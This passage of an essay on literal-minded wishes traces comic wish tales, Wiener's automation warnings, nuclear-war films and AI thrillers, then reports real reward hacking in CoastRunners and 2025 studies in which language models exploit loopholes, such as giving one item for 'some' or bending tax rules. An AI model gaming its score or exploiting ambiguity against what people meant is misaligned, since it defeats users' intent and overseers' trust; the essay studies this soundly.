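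Most of these tests asked people to imagine a distance, but *The Rise and Fall of Humor* (McGraw, Williams and Warren, 2013) followed a real disaster, Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in October 2012. Jarrett (2014), in *Locating the "sweet spot" when jokes about tragedy are seen as funny*, reports that the researchers recruited more than a thousand people online at ten times, from the day before landfall until the following February, and asked them to rate three tweets supposedly written by the hurricane. In one, the hurricane says it has wrecked a Starbucks and is now "a pumpkin spice hurricane".

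People found the tweets funny before the storm arrived, but less funny over the following days as the damage became clear. The ratings began to climb again two weeks after the storm, peaked on day 36, and then declined until the last reading on day 99. The saying that comedy is tragedy plus time would explain the rise but not the decline. According to benign violation theory, the tweets were less funny by day 99 because the storm no longer seemed threatening enough.

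The jokes may also have become less funny because people had stopped talking about Sandy and the jokes were old news. The decline would look much the same whether people felt less threatened or had lost interest, and a study of three tweets about one storm can't easily separate the two explanations.

Wish tales don't seem to fade in this way. People have told the sausage story for centuries, and the mishap happens anew in each telling. In fiction, the teller controls how distant the harm feels, however old the story is. Jacobs's plot, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death, is a sick joke when told in one sentence, but most readers don't laugh when Jacobs tells it over several pages.

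### What critics hold against the theory

*Benign violation* may be as loose a term as *incongruity*. It covers both a sausage on the nose and a pun, which in McGraw and Warren's account breaks one rule of language while keeping another. In one of their own stories, a sausage company hires a rabbi to advertise its pork. The story made 62 per cent of readers laugh, more than any of the others, though only 21 per cent thought what happened in it was wrong. McGraw and Warren can reasonably answer that a violation need not be immoral, and that readers can see a rabbi breaking a rule they don't hold themselves. But then asking people whether something is wrong isn't a good way to find out whether they have seen a violation.

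The theory also claims that its conditions are both *sufficient* and *necessary* for humor, so everything that meets them is funny and nothing else is. But crossing an empty street against a red light is both wrong and all right, and nobody laughs. A defender would have to say that the pedestrian no longer feels any violation, and would need evidence for this other than the missing laugh. In *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, Earleywine and Mankoff question whether the conditions are necessary, though they credit the theory as one of the few that state necessary and sufficient conditions.

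The psychologist Daniel Berlyne's rival theory, that people enjoy humour most when they are moderately excited, can also explain the results on distance. Distance calms people as well as reassuring them, so his theory would also predict that distance makes a tragedy funnier and a mishap less funny. McGraw and colleagues accept that their data fit this theory, but they reject it because other experiments found that people find jokes funnier the more excited they are, even at high levels of excitement.

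McGraw and colleagues' best defence against the charge that their theory is vague is that they made a prediction that could have failed. Superiority theory and several others can also explain why distance helps people laugh at disasters. But according to McGraw and colleagues, only their theory predicted that a stubbed toe would be less funny from further away, and it was.

Benign violation theory explains less about how a joke is built. It explains why a wife with a sausage on her nose is funnier than a dead son, but a wasp sting on the nose would also be a harmless violation and would make a much poorer story. The sausage is better because it is what she wished for. Warren, in *Humor is more (and less) than incongruity*, objects to the puzzle-solving account of humour because tickling and pranks leave nothing to work out. Literal compliance always leaves something to work out, so incongruity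 and benign violation can both help explain wish tales. The audience laughs at the match between the wish and the result, but only if the result seems benign enough.

### The Simpsons buy a monkey's paw

In "Treehouse of Horror II", the 1991 Halloween episode of *The Simpsons*, Lisa dreams that her father, Homer, buys a monkey's paw in Morocco. Baby Maggie wishes for a new pacifier and gets one. Bart wishes for the family to be rich and famous, and soon everybody is sick of them. Lisa wishes for world peace, so the nations destroy their weapons, and two aliens conquer the Earth with a slingshot and a club. Homer then asks for a turkey sandwich, on the condition that there are no zombie turkeys, he doesn't turn into a turkey and there are no other weird surprises. The sandwich arrives, but the turkey is a little dry. He gives the paw to his neighbour Ned Flanders, who uses it to get rid of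 the aliens and turn his house into a castle.

The Simpsons version keeps the previous owner's warning and the wishes that go wrong, but changes most of what made the Whites' story painful. The wishes now harm Homer's sandwich, the family's reputation and the whole human race, which is too large and vague a victim to mourn. Flanders can undo the alien conquest, so the loss isn't permanent. The audience also feels distant from the events because it is watching a cartoon character's nightmare about aliens with a slingshot.

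The cartoon is funny even though the conquest of the Earth is far worse than one accident in a factory. The other changes to the story make even an enormous loss seem harmless.

Homer is also the only wisher here who tries to word his wish carefully. His exclusions are sensible enough after what happened to Bart and Lisa, and the paw follows all of them, but he doesn't specify that the meat should be moist. This turns Jacobs's plot back into the sausage tale, because the wish leads to a disappointing supper instead of a son's death. If the paw had killed Marge to get the turkey, the gap in Homer's wording would have been just as easy to see, but the scene would have been very hard to laugh at.

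### Why Wiener chose the horror story

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he used Jacobs's story to explain his worry about automation. He called magic "singularly literal-minded" because it grants what people ask for, regardless of what they meant or should have asked for. A man who asks for £200 without adding that his son must live will get the money whether his son lives or dies. Wiener expected automatic machines to be just as literal, especially machines that learn.

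Such machines already existed. At IBM, Arthur Samuel had written a program that improved at draughts by playing. Wiener pointed out that a machine told to win a game will disregard everything except victory under the rules. That does no harm in draughts, but he feared that the United States, the Soviet Union or both might be thinking of letting a learning machine decide when to launch their atomic weapons. The machine would learn from a war game and pursue whatever counted as victory in that game, even if that exterminated its own side.

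Suppose the machine has two plans. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of victory, and most of the country survives. The second gives a 95 per cent chance, and nobody survives. If the machine's score depends only on victory, it will choose the second.

Somebody could add survival to the score, but Wiener doubted that anyone would get it right. The rules of war games had always lagged behind real wars, and nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He also thought generals and missile companies had reasons to play down the hunger and disease that would follow. Many of them, he wrote, would ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive".

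People usually avoid such mistakes by comparing each stage with what they expected and turning back if they don't like it. Wiener called this feedback, and thought the danger grew when designers built the feedback into a machine that nobody could inspect until it had finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab before it hit a tree. A failsafe makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding, but it helps only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

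The sausage tale would have illustrated this badly, because the old couple get excellent feedback. They see the sausage on her nose at once and have a wish left to remove it. They also never meant to make the first two wishes, since the old woman was sighing and her husband was swearing. Being asked "Are you sure?" would have kept them from wasting those two wishes, but it wouldn't have helped Mr White, who was sure that he wanted £200.

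Some comic wish tales do depend on a condition that the wisher forgot. In a bawdy one from the *1001 Nights*, which Ashliman reprints, a man prays for a larger penis, finds that he can no longer move, prays to be rid of it and loses it altogether. His prayers are answered as literally as any wish in Jacobs. But he has a third prayer left, and he uses it to get back what he had at the beginning. The story would be a misleading guide to atomic war because it suggests that one can always ask again.

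Wiener seems to have seen the problem. He doesn't discuss comedy, but he tells three tales in which people are less and less able to save themselves. In the first, a fisherman tricks a murderous jinni back into its jar. In the second, the sorcerer comes home in time to rescue his apprentice, but Wiener dismisses him as a *deus ex machina*, a rescuer the author brings in from outside. In the third, Wiener says, Jacobs carried the principle to "its stark logical conclusion". Wiener makes the story even starker in his retelling by sending Herbert off to work before Morris begins his stories, which removes the piano chords and the family's jokes.

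Samuel Arbesman, writing about sixty years later, reads the passage as an early discussion of AI alignment. But Jacobs's story is weaker evidence about machines than Wiener made it sound, because the paw was made to hurt whoever used it. Morris explains that the holy man wanted to prove that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. A merely literal power could have found £200 in many ways, most of which wouldn't have killed anyone. Wiener's war machine would choose the plan that nobody survives even if its maker meant no harm, because its score didn't include survival. It could choose the other plan if somebody had included it.

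## What comedy can say about AI that thrillers cannot, and the reverse

In 1964, the year Wiener published his warning about learning machines and atomic weapons, cinemas showed two films about an accidental nuclear attack. Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January, and Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, which tells a very similar story as a serious thriller, followed in October. Together they come close to a controlled comparison of the two genres.

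### The same war as a comedy and a thriller

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the American general Jack D. Ripper believes that the Soviets are polluting Americans' bodily fluids with fluoride, and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. Only he knows the code to recall them. The President telephones the Soviet Premier, who is drunk, and learns that the Soviets have built a Doomsday Machine. Its buried bombs will go off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, and will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years. A British officer works out the recall code from the general's doodles, but one bomber has a broken radio and flies on to drop its bomb.

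In *Fail Safe*, an electrical fault in a computer sends six bombers what looks like a valid order to destroy Moscow. The crews must ignore anyone who tells them by radio to turn back, because an enemy could imitate the voice, so they ignore the President, and their commander ignores his wife. One bomber gets through. To convince the Soviets that the attack was an accident and prevent a larger war, the President has an American general drop an atomic bomb on New York.

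Kubrick adapted *Dr. Strangelove* from a third version of the story, *Red Alert* (1958), a serious novel by the former Royal Air Force officer Peter George. Ebiri (2009) points out in *Doctor's Orders* that the comedy keeps a surprising amount of the novel's structure, incident and character. The novel behind *Fail Safe* was so similar to *Red Alert* that Kubrick and George sued.

| | *Red Alert* | *Dr. Strangelove* | *Fail Safe* |
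|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the attack | A general's order | A general's order | An electrical fault |
| What the President offers the Soviets | Atlantic City | The bombers' targets and flight plans | New York |
| What the last bomber hits | Empty land | A Soviet target | Moscow |
| At the end | Both countries survive | The Doomsday Machine goes off | Moscow and New York are gone |

Deep Focus Review notes that a mad general causes the trouble in *Red Alert*, the source of Kubrick's comedy, while a faulty signal causes it in *Fail-Safe*, the source of Lumet's thriller. So the comedy has a villain and the thriller doesn't, the reverse of what one might expect. The comedy also has the deadliest ending, with nearly everybody killed, whereas Lumet's film ends with two cities destroyed and George's novel avoids catastrophe by luck.

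*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* both show rules being followed literally. The Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is meant to deter an attack, but it is built to explode after one, when it is too late to deter anyone. It also explodes if anyone tries to disarm it, so the Premier can't stop it even though the attack was a mistake. In *Fail Safe*, the pilots follow a rule to ignore orders spoken over the radio. The rule is sensible, but it fails in the one case where the voice really is the President's.

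### Why Kubrick gave up on a serious film

Kubrick set out to write a serious script. He told the critic Joseph Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that he kept discarding ideas because people would laugh at them. After a month or so he realised that these ideas were the most truthful, and decided to make what he called a "nightmare comedy".

In one of his examples, the British officer has the recall code but no change for the telephone, and the White House won't accept a collect call from him. He asks an American colonel to shoot the lock off a Coca-Cola machine for the coins. The colonel is shocked, because the machine is private property. In another, the Soviet Premier forgets the telephone number of his own military headquarters and suggests that the President try directory enquiries in Omsk.

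Kubrick's research pushed him the same way and gave him some of the deadpan in *Dr. Strangelove*. He had got to know the strategist Herman Kahn, who could talk with a straight face about "megadeaths", his word for deaths counted in millions. According to Ebiri, Kubrick told the novelist Joseph Heller that incongruity was one source of laughter, and described sitting in a room with somebody whose wall chart read "tragic but distinguishable postwar environments".

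Stanley Kubrick's producing partner, James B. Harris, wanted straightforward suspense, according to DGA (2013), the magazine of the Directors Guild of America. The two had stayed up late laughing over the script, but when Kubrick later called to say he was making an actual comedy, Harris thought Kubrick was about to destroy his own career.

The biggest change Kubrick made to George's book was in how well things work. George's military runs fairly smoothly, while Kubrick's can hardly complete a telephone call. Ebiri thinks one could remove most of the comic moments from the first half of the film and still have a suspenseful drama. Kubrick himself cut a custard-pie fight in the War Room because he thought it was farce and didn't suit the satire. In his first letter to George, he had listed the automatic Russian bombs among the things that made the book "unusable", but he could use them in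 a comedy.

*Fail Safe* is good evidence against Kubrick's claim to Gelmis that comedy was the only way to tell the story of *Dr. Strangelove*. Lumet told much the same story without jokes, and critics liked it.

*Dr. Strangelove* was more popular than *Fail Safe*, but it had the advantage of opening nine months earlier. It took $9.7 million at the box office, while *Fail Safe* earned $1.8 million in rentals, which are only the distributor's share of ticket sales. Columbia Pictures, which was already distributing *Dr. Strangelove*, bought *Fail Safe* when it settled the lawsuit, and Kubrick insisted that his film come out first. By the time Lumet's film opened, audiences could already have seen the same war treated as comedy.

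Experts objected to the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, and one at the Institute for Strategic Studies called its events "impossible on a dozen counts", according to an essay by the journalist Eric Schlosser quoted in *The Purity of the Essence of 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014). Schlosser argues, in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Dr. Not-So-Strangelove* (2014), that Kubrick described the dangers of nuclear command far more accurately than the White House, the Pentagon or the press did. Few viewers could have known this at the time, because the government kept almost everything about the weapons secret. When viewers can't check the facts, they are likely to assume that a satirist who exaggerates nothing has made up the strangest parts.

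The film critic Pauline Kael had a different complaint, which Roberts (2014), in *Seriously Strange*, also takes from Schlosser's essay. She thought *Dr. Strangelove* mocked madness without showing any possibility of sanity, and that artists who warn about war never explain how people are supposed to regain control. *Fail Safe* does show a President regaining control, but he sacrifices New York to do it.

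### Testing the comic advantages on AI thrillers

The comic stories told so far suggest that comedy can easily do five things. It can show a disaster that nobody wanted, or one that begins with a trivial goal. It can put vain or incompetent people in charge of the design and surround them with institutions that follow procedure. It can also repeat a failure until the audience sees the logic behind it. Some well-known AI thrillers also do a few of these things.

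| Film | The machine's aim | Its maker | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To get out of the house where its maker keeps it | The vain head of a search company | Charms a young programmer into helping, then leaves him locked in |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | To cure the sick and repair the planet | The wife and a friend of a dying scientist, who upload his mind | Heals people and takes control of them |
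| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Peace, by way of human extinction | Tony Stark, a brilliant and reckless inventor | Lifts a city into the sky in order to drop it |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Control of the world's information, then of its nuclear weapons | Makers who hardly appear | Deceives governments, armies and spies |

None of these thriller machines has a trivial goal. In Douglas Adams's novel, a request for a cup of tea nearly gets everyone on the ship killed, but thriller writers prefer goals like freedom, peace or power because they need a formidable opponent, and a drinks machine is hard to take seriously as one. A viewer could therefore conclude that only ambitious machines are dangerous, even though Soares's broom is dangerous with no goal beyond a full cauldron.

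Villains are a less reliable test, because the AI in a thriller isn't always one. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* calls the Entity, the AI in the *Mission: Impossible* films, "malevolent and seemingly omnipotent", and Ultron openly despises people. But the robot Ava in *Ex Machina* is a prisoner whose maker intends to replace her, and viewers can side with her throughout. *Transcendence* ends by suggesting that the uploaded scientist meant well all along, and that his enemies wrecked the world's technology out of fear of him.

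*Age of Ultron* even begins like a wish tale. Stark wants a machine that will bring peace, and Ultron decides that the surest way is to get rid of the people, much as Son of Anton dealt with the bugs. A comic writer might have stopped there, with Ultron reporting in a level voice that there would be no more wars after Thursday. The film instead gives Ultron a grudge against its maker and a taste for sarcasm, which turns a story about a misread wish into one about a feud.

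Both genres have vain designers. Nathan, who built Ava, and Stark are at least as pleased with themselves as Gilfoyle. But thrillers seldom have incompetent designers, because they need machines that work frighteningly well. Comedy can show mistakes that a busy politician might make but a film genius would not. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Premier has built the ultimate deterrent and told nobody, because he is saving the announcement for the Party Congress the following week.

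In the *Mission: Impossible* films, Ethan Hunt regularly saves the world by disobeying his superiors. Obedient characters, such as the colonel guarding the Coca-Cola machine or Bergson's customs officers, work better in comedy. But the thriller *Fail Safe* also depends on obedience. When its commander takes his wife's pleading for an enemy trick, he follows a rule as faithfully as the colonel does, and the scene isn't funny.

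Comedy also relies on repetition. Viewers of *Dr. Strangelove* soon learn to expect trouble whenever somebody picks up a telephone, just as the audience for Lazy Jack learns to expect it from each errand. A cunning machine such as the Entity changes its plan whenever the heroes discover it. Viewers see how powerful the machine is but get few chances to see how it goes wrong.

### Serious films in which the machine means no harm

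Three older films show how far a serious story can go with these supposedly comic materials.

In Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills all but one of the crew. Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because he couldn't accept evidence of his own fallibility. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, the trouble starts when HAL is ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicts with his duty to report accurately. HAL is neither malicious nor power-hungry in either version. He also has the level voice of a comic machine. Kubrick replaced an actor who sounded too colloquially American with one whose accent was "bland". The same mild manner that makes a robot like Hymie seem harmlessly indifferent is one of the most frightening things about HAL.

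In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and makes sure nobody can switch it off. The computer, Colossus, links up with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to fire the missiles unless people obey. Colossus does prevent war, which makes the film a kind of wish tale.

*WarGames* (1983) comes closest to the comic pattern. A teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts playing Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and can't distinguish the game from a real war. To stop it, the characters have it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that good players always draw. It then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds no winner in any, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play," a line quoted in The War Zone's *The Movie War Games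 Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

The machine in *WarGames* has a trivial goal and no malice, and it repeats its failure until the logic is plain even to the machine. The film has some jokes, but people watch it mainly for the suspense. So none of the five features is exclusive to comedy. The recent thrillers use them less than comedies do, but these are famous films, not a random sample, so they can't show how strong the tendency is across the genre.

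### Deception, loss and fear

Thrillers are better than comedies at showing a machine that lies. In Ex Machina, Nathan brings a programmer, Caleb, to his house to test whether Ava, a robot Nathan built, has a mind. During power cuts, when she says nobody can overhear them, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan, and Caleb plans her escape. Nathan eventually explains that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out. By then she has succeeded, and many viewers who wanted her to escape learn what it is like to be deceived, because they were deceived too.

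In a joke about literal compliance, by contrast, the audience has to see both the literal meaning of the order and what the master meant by it, so the writer must make the misreading obvious. Eulenspiegel deceives the baker but never the reader, and the kitchen robot doesn't deceive anybody. Someone who knew AI only from such stories would expect a machine's mistakes to be easy to spot.

*Dead Reckoning* opens with a simpler deception. A submarine's instruments show its crew an enemy that isn't there. They fire a torpedo at it, the enemy vanishes, and the torpedo turns round and sinks them. With a few changes this could be slapstick, since the crew has hit itself, but in the film the sailors drown.

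People die in comedies too, but the audience seldom feels the loss. *Dr. Strangelove* ends with nuclear explosions set to the sentimental song "We'll Meet Again". Far fewer people die in the thriller *Fail Safe*, but the film shows viewers some of the victims. Near the end, the President listens on the telephone to his ambassador in Moscow until he hears the shriek of the receiver melting. The film then shows New Yorkers on an ordinary day, and each shot freezes at the moment the bomb goes off.

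Situation comedies also have difficulty showing permanent harm, because the writers need to keep the same people in the same house. If a robot burns the house down, the house is usually back by the next episode, and regular viewers learn to expect that. Some comedies do allow permanent losses. *Silicon Valley* told a continuous story and let its company fail for good in the last episode.

Laughter also releases tension, while *Fail Safe* leaves its viewers tense when it ends. The thriller's fear probably lasts longer, though we can't tell from films alone, and psychologists have tested fear and humour directly.

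### Two presidents at Camp David

Two American presidents are known to have taken a machine thriller seriously. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the night after it opened. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) credits the film with directly influencing American policy on cyberattacks and computer surveillance. He drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

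The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to talk about nuclear arms negotiations. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone else had seen *WarGames*, and told them the plot at length. MEL Magazine reports that the officials tried not to smirk. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey answered, "the problem is much worse than you think," according to *WarGames and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

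The result was a directive, NSDD-145, which put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of securing the government's information systems. *Nervous System*, an article from the consultancy BRG, says the White House drafted it quickly, but Reagan did not sign it until September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. According to the same article, people inside the NSA had been warning about the problem for some time, and the film got the president to listen.

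Reagan's question was about the teenager, though. The directive dealt with people breaking into computers, not with a computer that pursues a game without understanding the stakes. *WarGames* was remarkably successful as a warning about hackers, but nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that anybody in the room noticed its warning about literal-minded machines.

The second case does concern AI, but the evidence is weaker. Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David in 2023, before he signed an executive order on AI that October. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

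The A.V. Club's headline said that Biden apparently started taking AI seriously because of the film, which is more than Reed claimed. The Independent reported that in the months before the order, Biden discussed AI twice with his science advisers, raised it at two cabinet meetings, and questioned industry leaders about what the technology could do. Reed was one aide speaking while promoting the order. His remark can support the view that the film added to Biden's worry, but not that the order would have been different without the film. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

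The Pentagon also treated *Red Alert* as a serious cautionary tale, according to the part of Schlosser's essay quoted in *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014). Before Kubrick made his film, and without his or George's knowledge, a senior Defense Department official sent the thriller to every member of a scientific committee that advised the Pentagon on ballistic missiles. Those advisers read the thriller, but they weren't choosing it over the comedy, which didn't exist yet.

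The Air Force made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to refute both *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes it as an attempt to answer questions about whether the United States really controlled its nuclear weapons. The documentary was meant to show that only the President could order their use and that an unauthorised launch would be very difficult. The Air Force never used it in public, for reasons that the National Security Archive says remain puzzling. Both the comedy and the thriller made the Air Force worry about its image, so the episode doesn't favour either genre.

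Teachers have long used *Dr. Strangelove* in their classes. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, by the political scientist Dan Lindley (2009), is a guide to teaching nuclear strategy with the film. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Lindley that the film teaches everything there is to know about nuclear strategy, which Lindley considers only a mild overstatement. A teacher can also tell students which of the absurd parts were accurate, whereas audiences in 1964 had to guess.

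### An AI comedy of 2026

Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in February 2026, is a comedy about an AI catastrophe. A shabby man, played by Sam Rockwell, walks into a Los Angeles diner with a bomb under his transparent raincoat. He announces that he is from the future and that everything is going to go horribly wrong.

BFI's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* describes an opening scene in which the camera follows a coffee pot round a diner where every customer is scrolling on a phone, pacified by a stream of AI-generated content. The joke is about the customers, who are getting what they asked for. The trouble is that they like it, and no literal-minded servant has botched an order. An AI thriller would have little time for this, because its characters have to notice the threat before they can fight it.

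Critics disagreed about what the film does with the idea. Jake Coyle admired it as an absurdist satire in his Associated Press review, *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse*. The BFI's reviewer found the time traveller's rants about smartphones convincing but the performance an odd mixture of kookiness and lecturing. The A.V. Club called the film silly and simplistic. Walter Chaw, in his review *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die*, thought the time-travel plot was so cluttered that the film lost any use it might have had as satire.

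Chaw's complaint recalls the improvisers' rule of allowing only one oddity in a scene. Kubrick followed it when he cut the custard-pie fight. Verbinski's film has to explain a time traveller, a bomb and an apocalypse, which all compete for attention with the people who can't look up from their phones.

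## Whether real AI systems fail the way comic machines do

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a motorboat racing video game. A human player assumes the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the way, and the program learned only from the points. It circled in one place, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

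Suppose the course takes two minutes and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each, while a small circle passes three targets and takes five seconds. In two minutes, racing earns 200 points and circling earns 720, so a program that compares the two by points will circle for as long as the game continues.

A boat going round in circles while its rivals race past looks like something from a silent film, but the program steering it understood less than a comic servant like Amelia Bedelia, who at least knows what a chicken is. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. It also had no order to misread, because nobody had given it one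 in words.

If these failures come only from ignorance, a machine that understood people would avoid them. It would know, for example, that a boat in a boat race is supposed to race. Writers on AI argued for years about whether that understanding would be enough to prevent the failures.

### Could a machine be brilliant and still so literal?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the literal-minded superintelligence is a contradiction. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), considers an AI that floods a town because its orders were to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its orders were to make people happy. He calls such scenarios self-refuting, for roughly this reason:

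1. To do that much harm, the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains or transmute elements.
2. Working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, and so is balancing goals that conflict.
3. A machine that brilliant would therefore not cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

He also argues that people clever enough to build such a thing would not be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Engineers test and adjust other technologies as they go, and he notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

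Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, had already made a similar case by asking what the machine would have to believe. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, imagines the programmers telling the AI that its plan for the drip comes from a design error. The scenario makes sense, he says, only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. He thinks no intelligent machine could coherently give that answer:

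1. A highly intelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. The nanny treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond question, even when its builders say it has made a mistake. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
3. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible contradicts itself.
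4. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

An online reply to him, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, objects that the nanny doesn't have to be certain of anything. It explains that, on Yudkowsky's view, the machine would understand from the protest that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. The machine would change its beliefs but not its plan, because nobody had programmed it to want what the programmers wanted.

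The kitchen robot from the beginning shows how this can be consistent. Suppose the father explains that he wanted clean plates, and the robot's confidence that this is what he wanted rises from 60 to 99.9 per cent. It still loses a point for each dirty dish the camera sees and gains nothing by pleasing him, so the shed is still the best place for the plates. None of the robot's beliefs is false, so it has no mistake to discover.

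Loosemore's argument does hold for a different kind of robot, one that aims to do what its makers intend but has guessed wrong about what that is. A protest would give that robot evidence about what its makers intend, so it would be irrational to carry on.

Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people can also get the instruction to ask before acting wrong. A machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire the programmers' brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that is supposed to ask before acting would surely ask before rewiring anyone. The two men seem to have had different designs in mind. A machine that treats approval as a score to maximise would count a rewired programmer as much as a contented one, while a machine that must ask before it does anything else would break its rule by rewiring them first. Somebody still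 has to give the machine the right version of the instruction early on, before it is clever enough to help with the wording.

Yudkowsky's best-known wish story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), makes a separate point, though readers often take it as an answer to people like Pinker. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to save his mother from a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he gives it her photograph and sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button and is set to avoid outcomes in which he presses it, but a burning beam flattens him before he can reach it.

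Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the thing granting it shares all the standards by which the wisher would judge the result. In a note of May 2024, he complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he once expected getting a superintelligence to understand or predict human values to be very difficult. He called this obviously false, pointing out that the pump isn't an AI and that the essay was about how much a machine would have to value.

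Earlier in his essay, Pinker dismisses the fear that clever machines will crave power by writing, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The same distinction supports his opponents, because it gives equally good reason to doubt that intelligence brings a wish to be helpful. His first argument therefore shows only that a brilliant machine would know what people meant by happiness, not that it would want to act on that knowledge.

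His argument about the makers is better because it doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Companies want products that do what customers mean, and they can train and test products for that. Researchers have been able to check whether companies succeed since about 2023, when they first had machines that understood ordinary language well enough to test.

### Language models and loopholes

A large language model is an AI system trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The first direct comparison of such models with people on loopholes was published in 2023 and is now dated. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* gave eight models the kind of story that Bridgers and colleagues had used with people. In one, a mother tells Kailani not to call her brother, and Kailani texts him instead.

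When the researchers asked for new loopholes, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced one in 59.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 77.4 per cent for people. Several smaller models produced mostly nonsense. Most models correctly rated a loophole as bringing less trouble than a refusal, but none reliably rated it as funnier, and the model that did worst on humour mostly gave blank answers.

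That experiment asked for loopholes, so it measured ability but not inclination. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a reason to use a loophole and tested whether they would. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several that anyone can download and run.

In the first task, the model had a stock of items, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them, meaning several. The model could refuse by giving none, or exploit a loophole by giving exactly one.

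Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or about two-thirds. Gemini often did the same, while Claude and Alibaba's Qwen models usually gave more than one. The models that gave more than one mostly increased the number when they had more to give, but those that tended to give one did so even from a stock of 10,000. The object's price made little difference for any of the models, though one would expect a person to give away paper clips more freely than sports cars.

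The researchers separately asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama 70B, Gemini and every other large model answered correctly every time, so ignorance of what the user wanted wasn't the problem, at least in these trials. When Llama explained why it was giving away one pencil, it wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that the smallest reading would satisfy the user while saving the most pencils.

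The second task used a sentence whose meaning depends on how its conditions are grouped. For example, a tax might be 30 per cent for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10 per cent for everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30 per cent if the donation alone is enough, but 10 per cent if the rule covers only Texans. Each problem also appeared with the two rates swapped, so if a model always read the sentence the same way, its client would pay 20 per cent on average. A model could get a lower average only by changing its reading to suit the client.

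The larger models did better than chance, both with taxes and in a card game that used the same trick for points. Claude exploited the ambiguity most, followed by Gemini and then GPT-4o, though even Claude passed up many opportunities. The same models nearly always obeyed when the rule had only one reading.

The tax results are hard to interpret because the models may not have known they were going against the government's wishes. When the researchers asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, the three commercial models chose "more" less than 40 per cent of the time, and Llama 70B did so only 7 per cent of the time. Some of the models reasoned that high taxes discourage economic activity and might bring in less revenue. A model that believes this doesn't think it is cheating the government. The card game is clearer evidence, because the large models correctly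 said that their opponent would like them to score fewer points.

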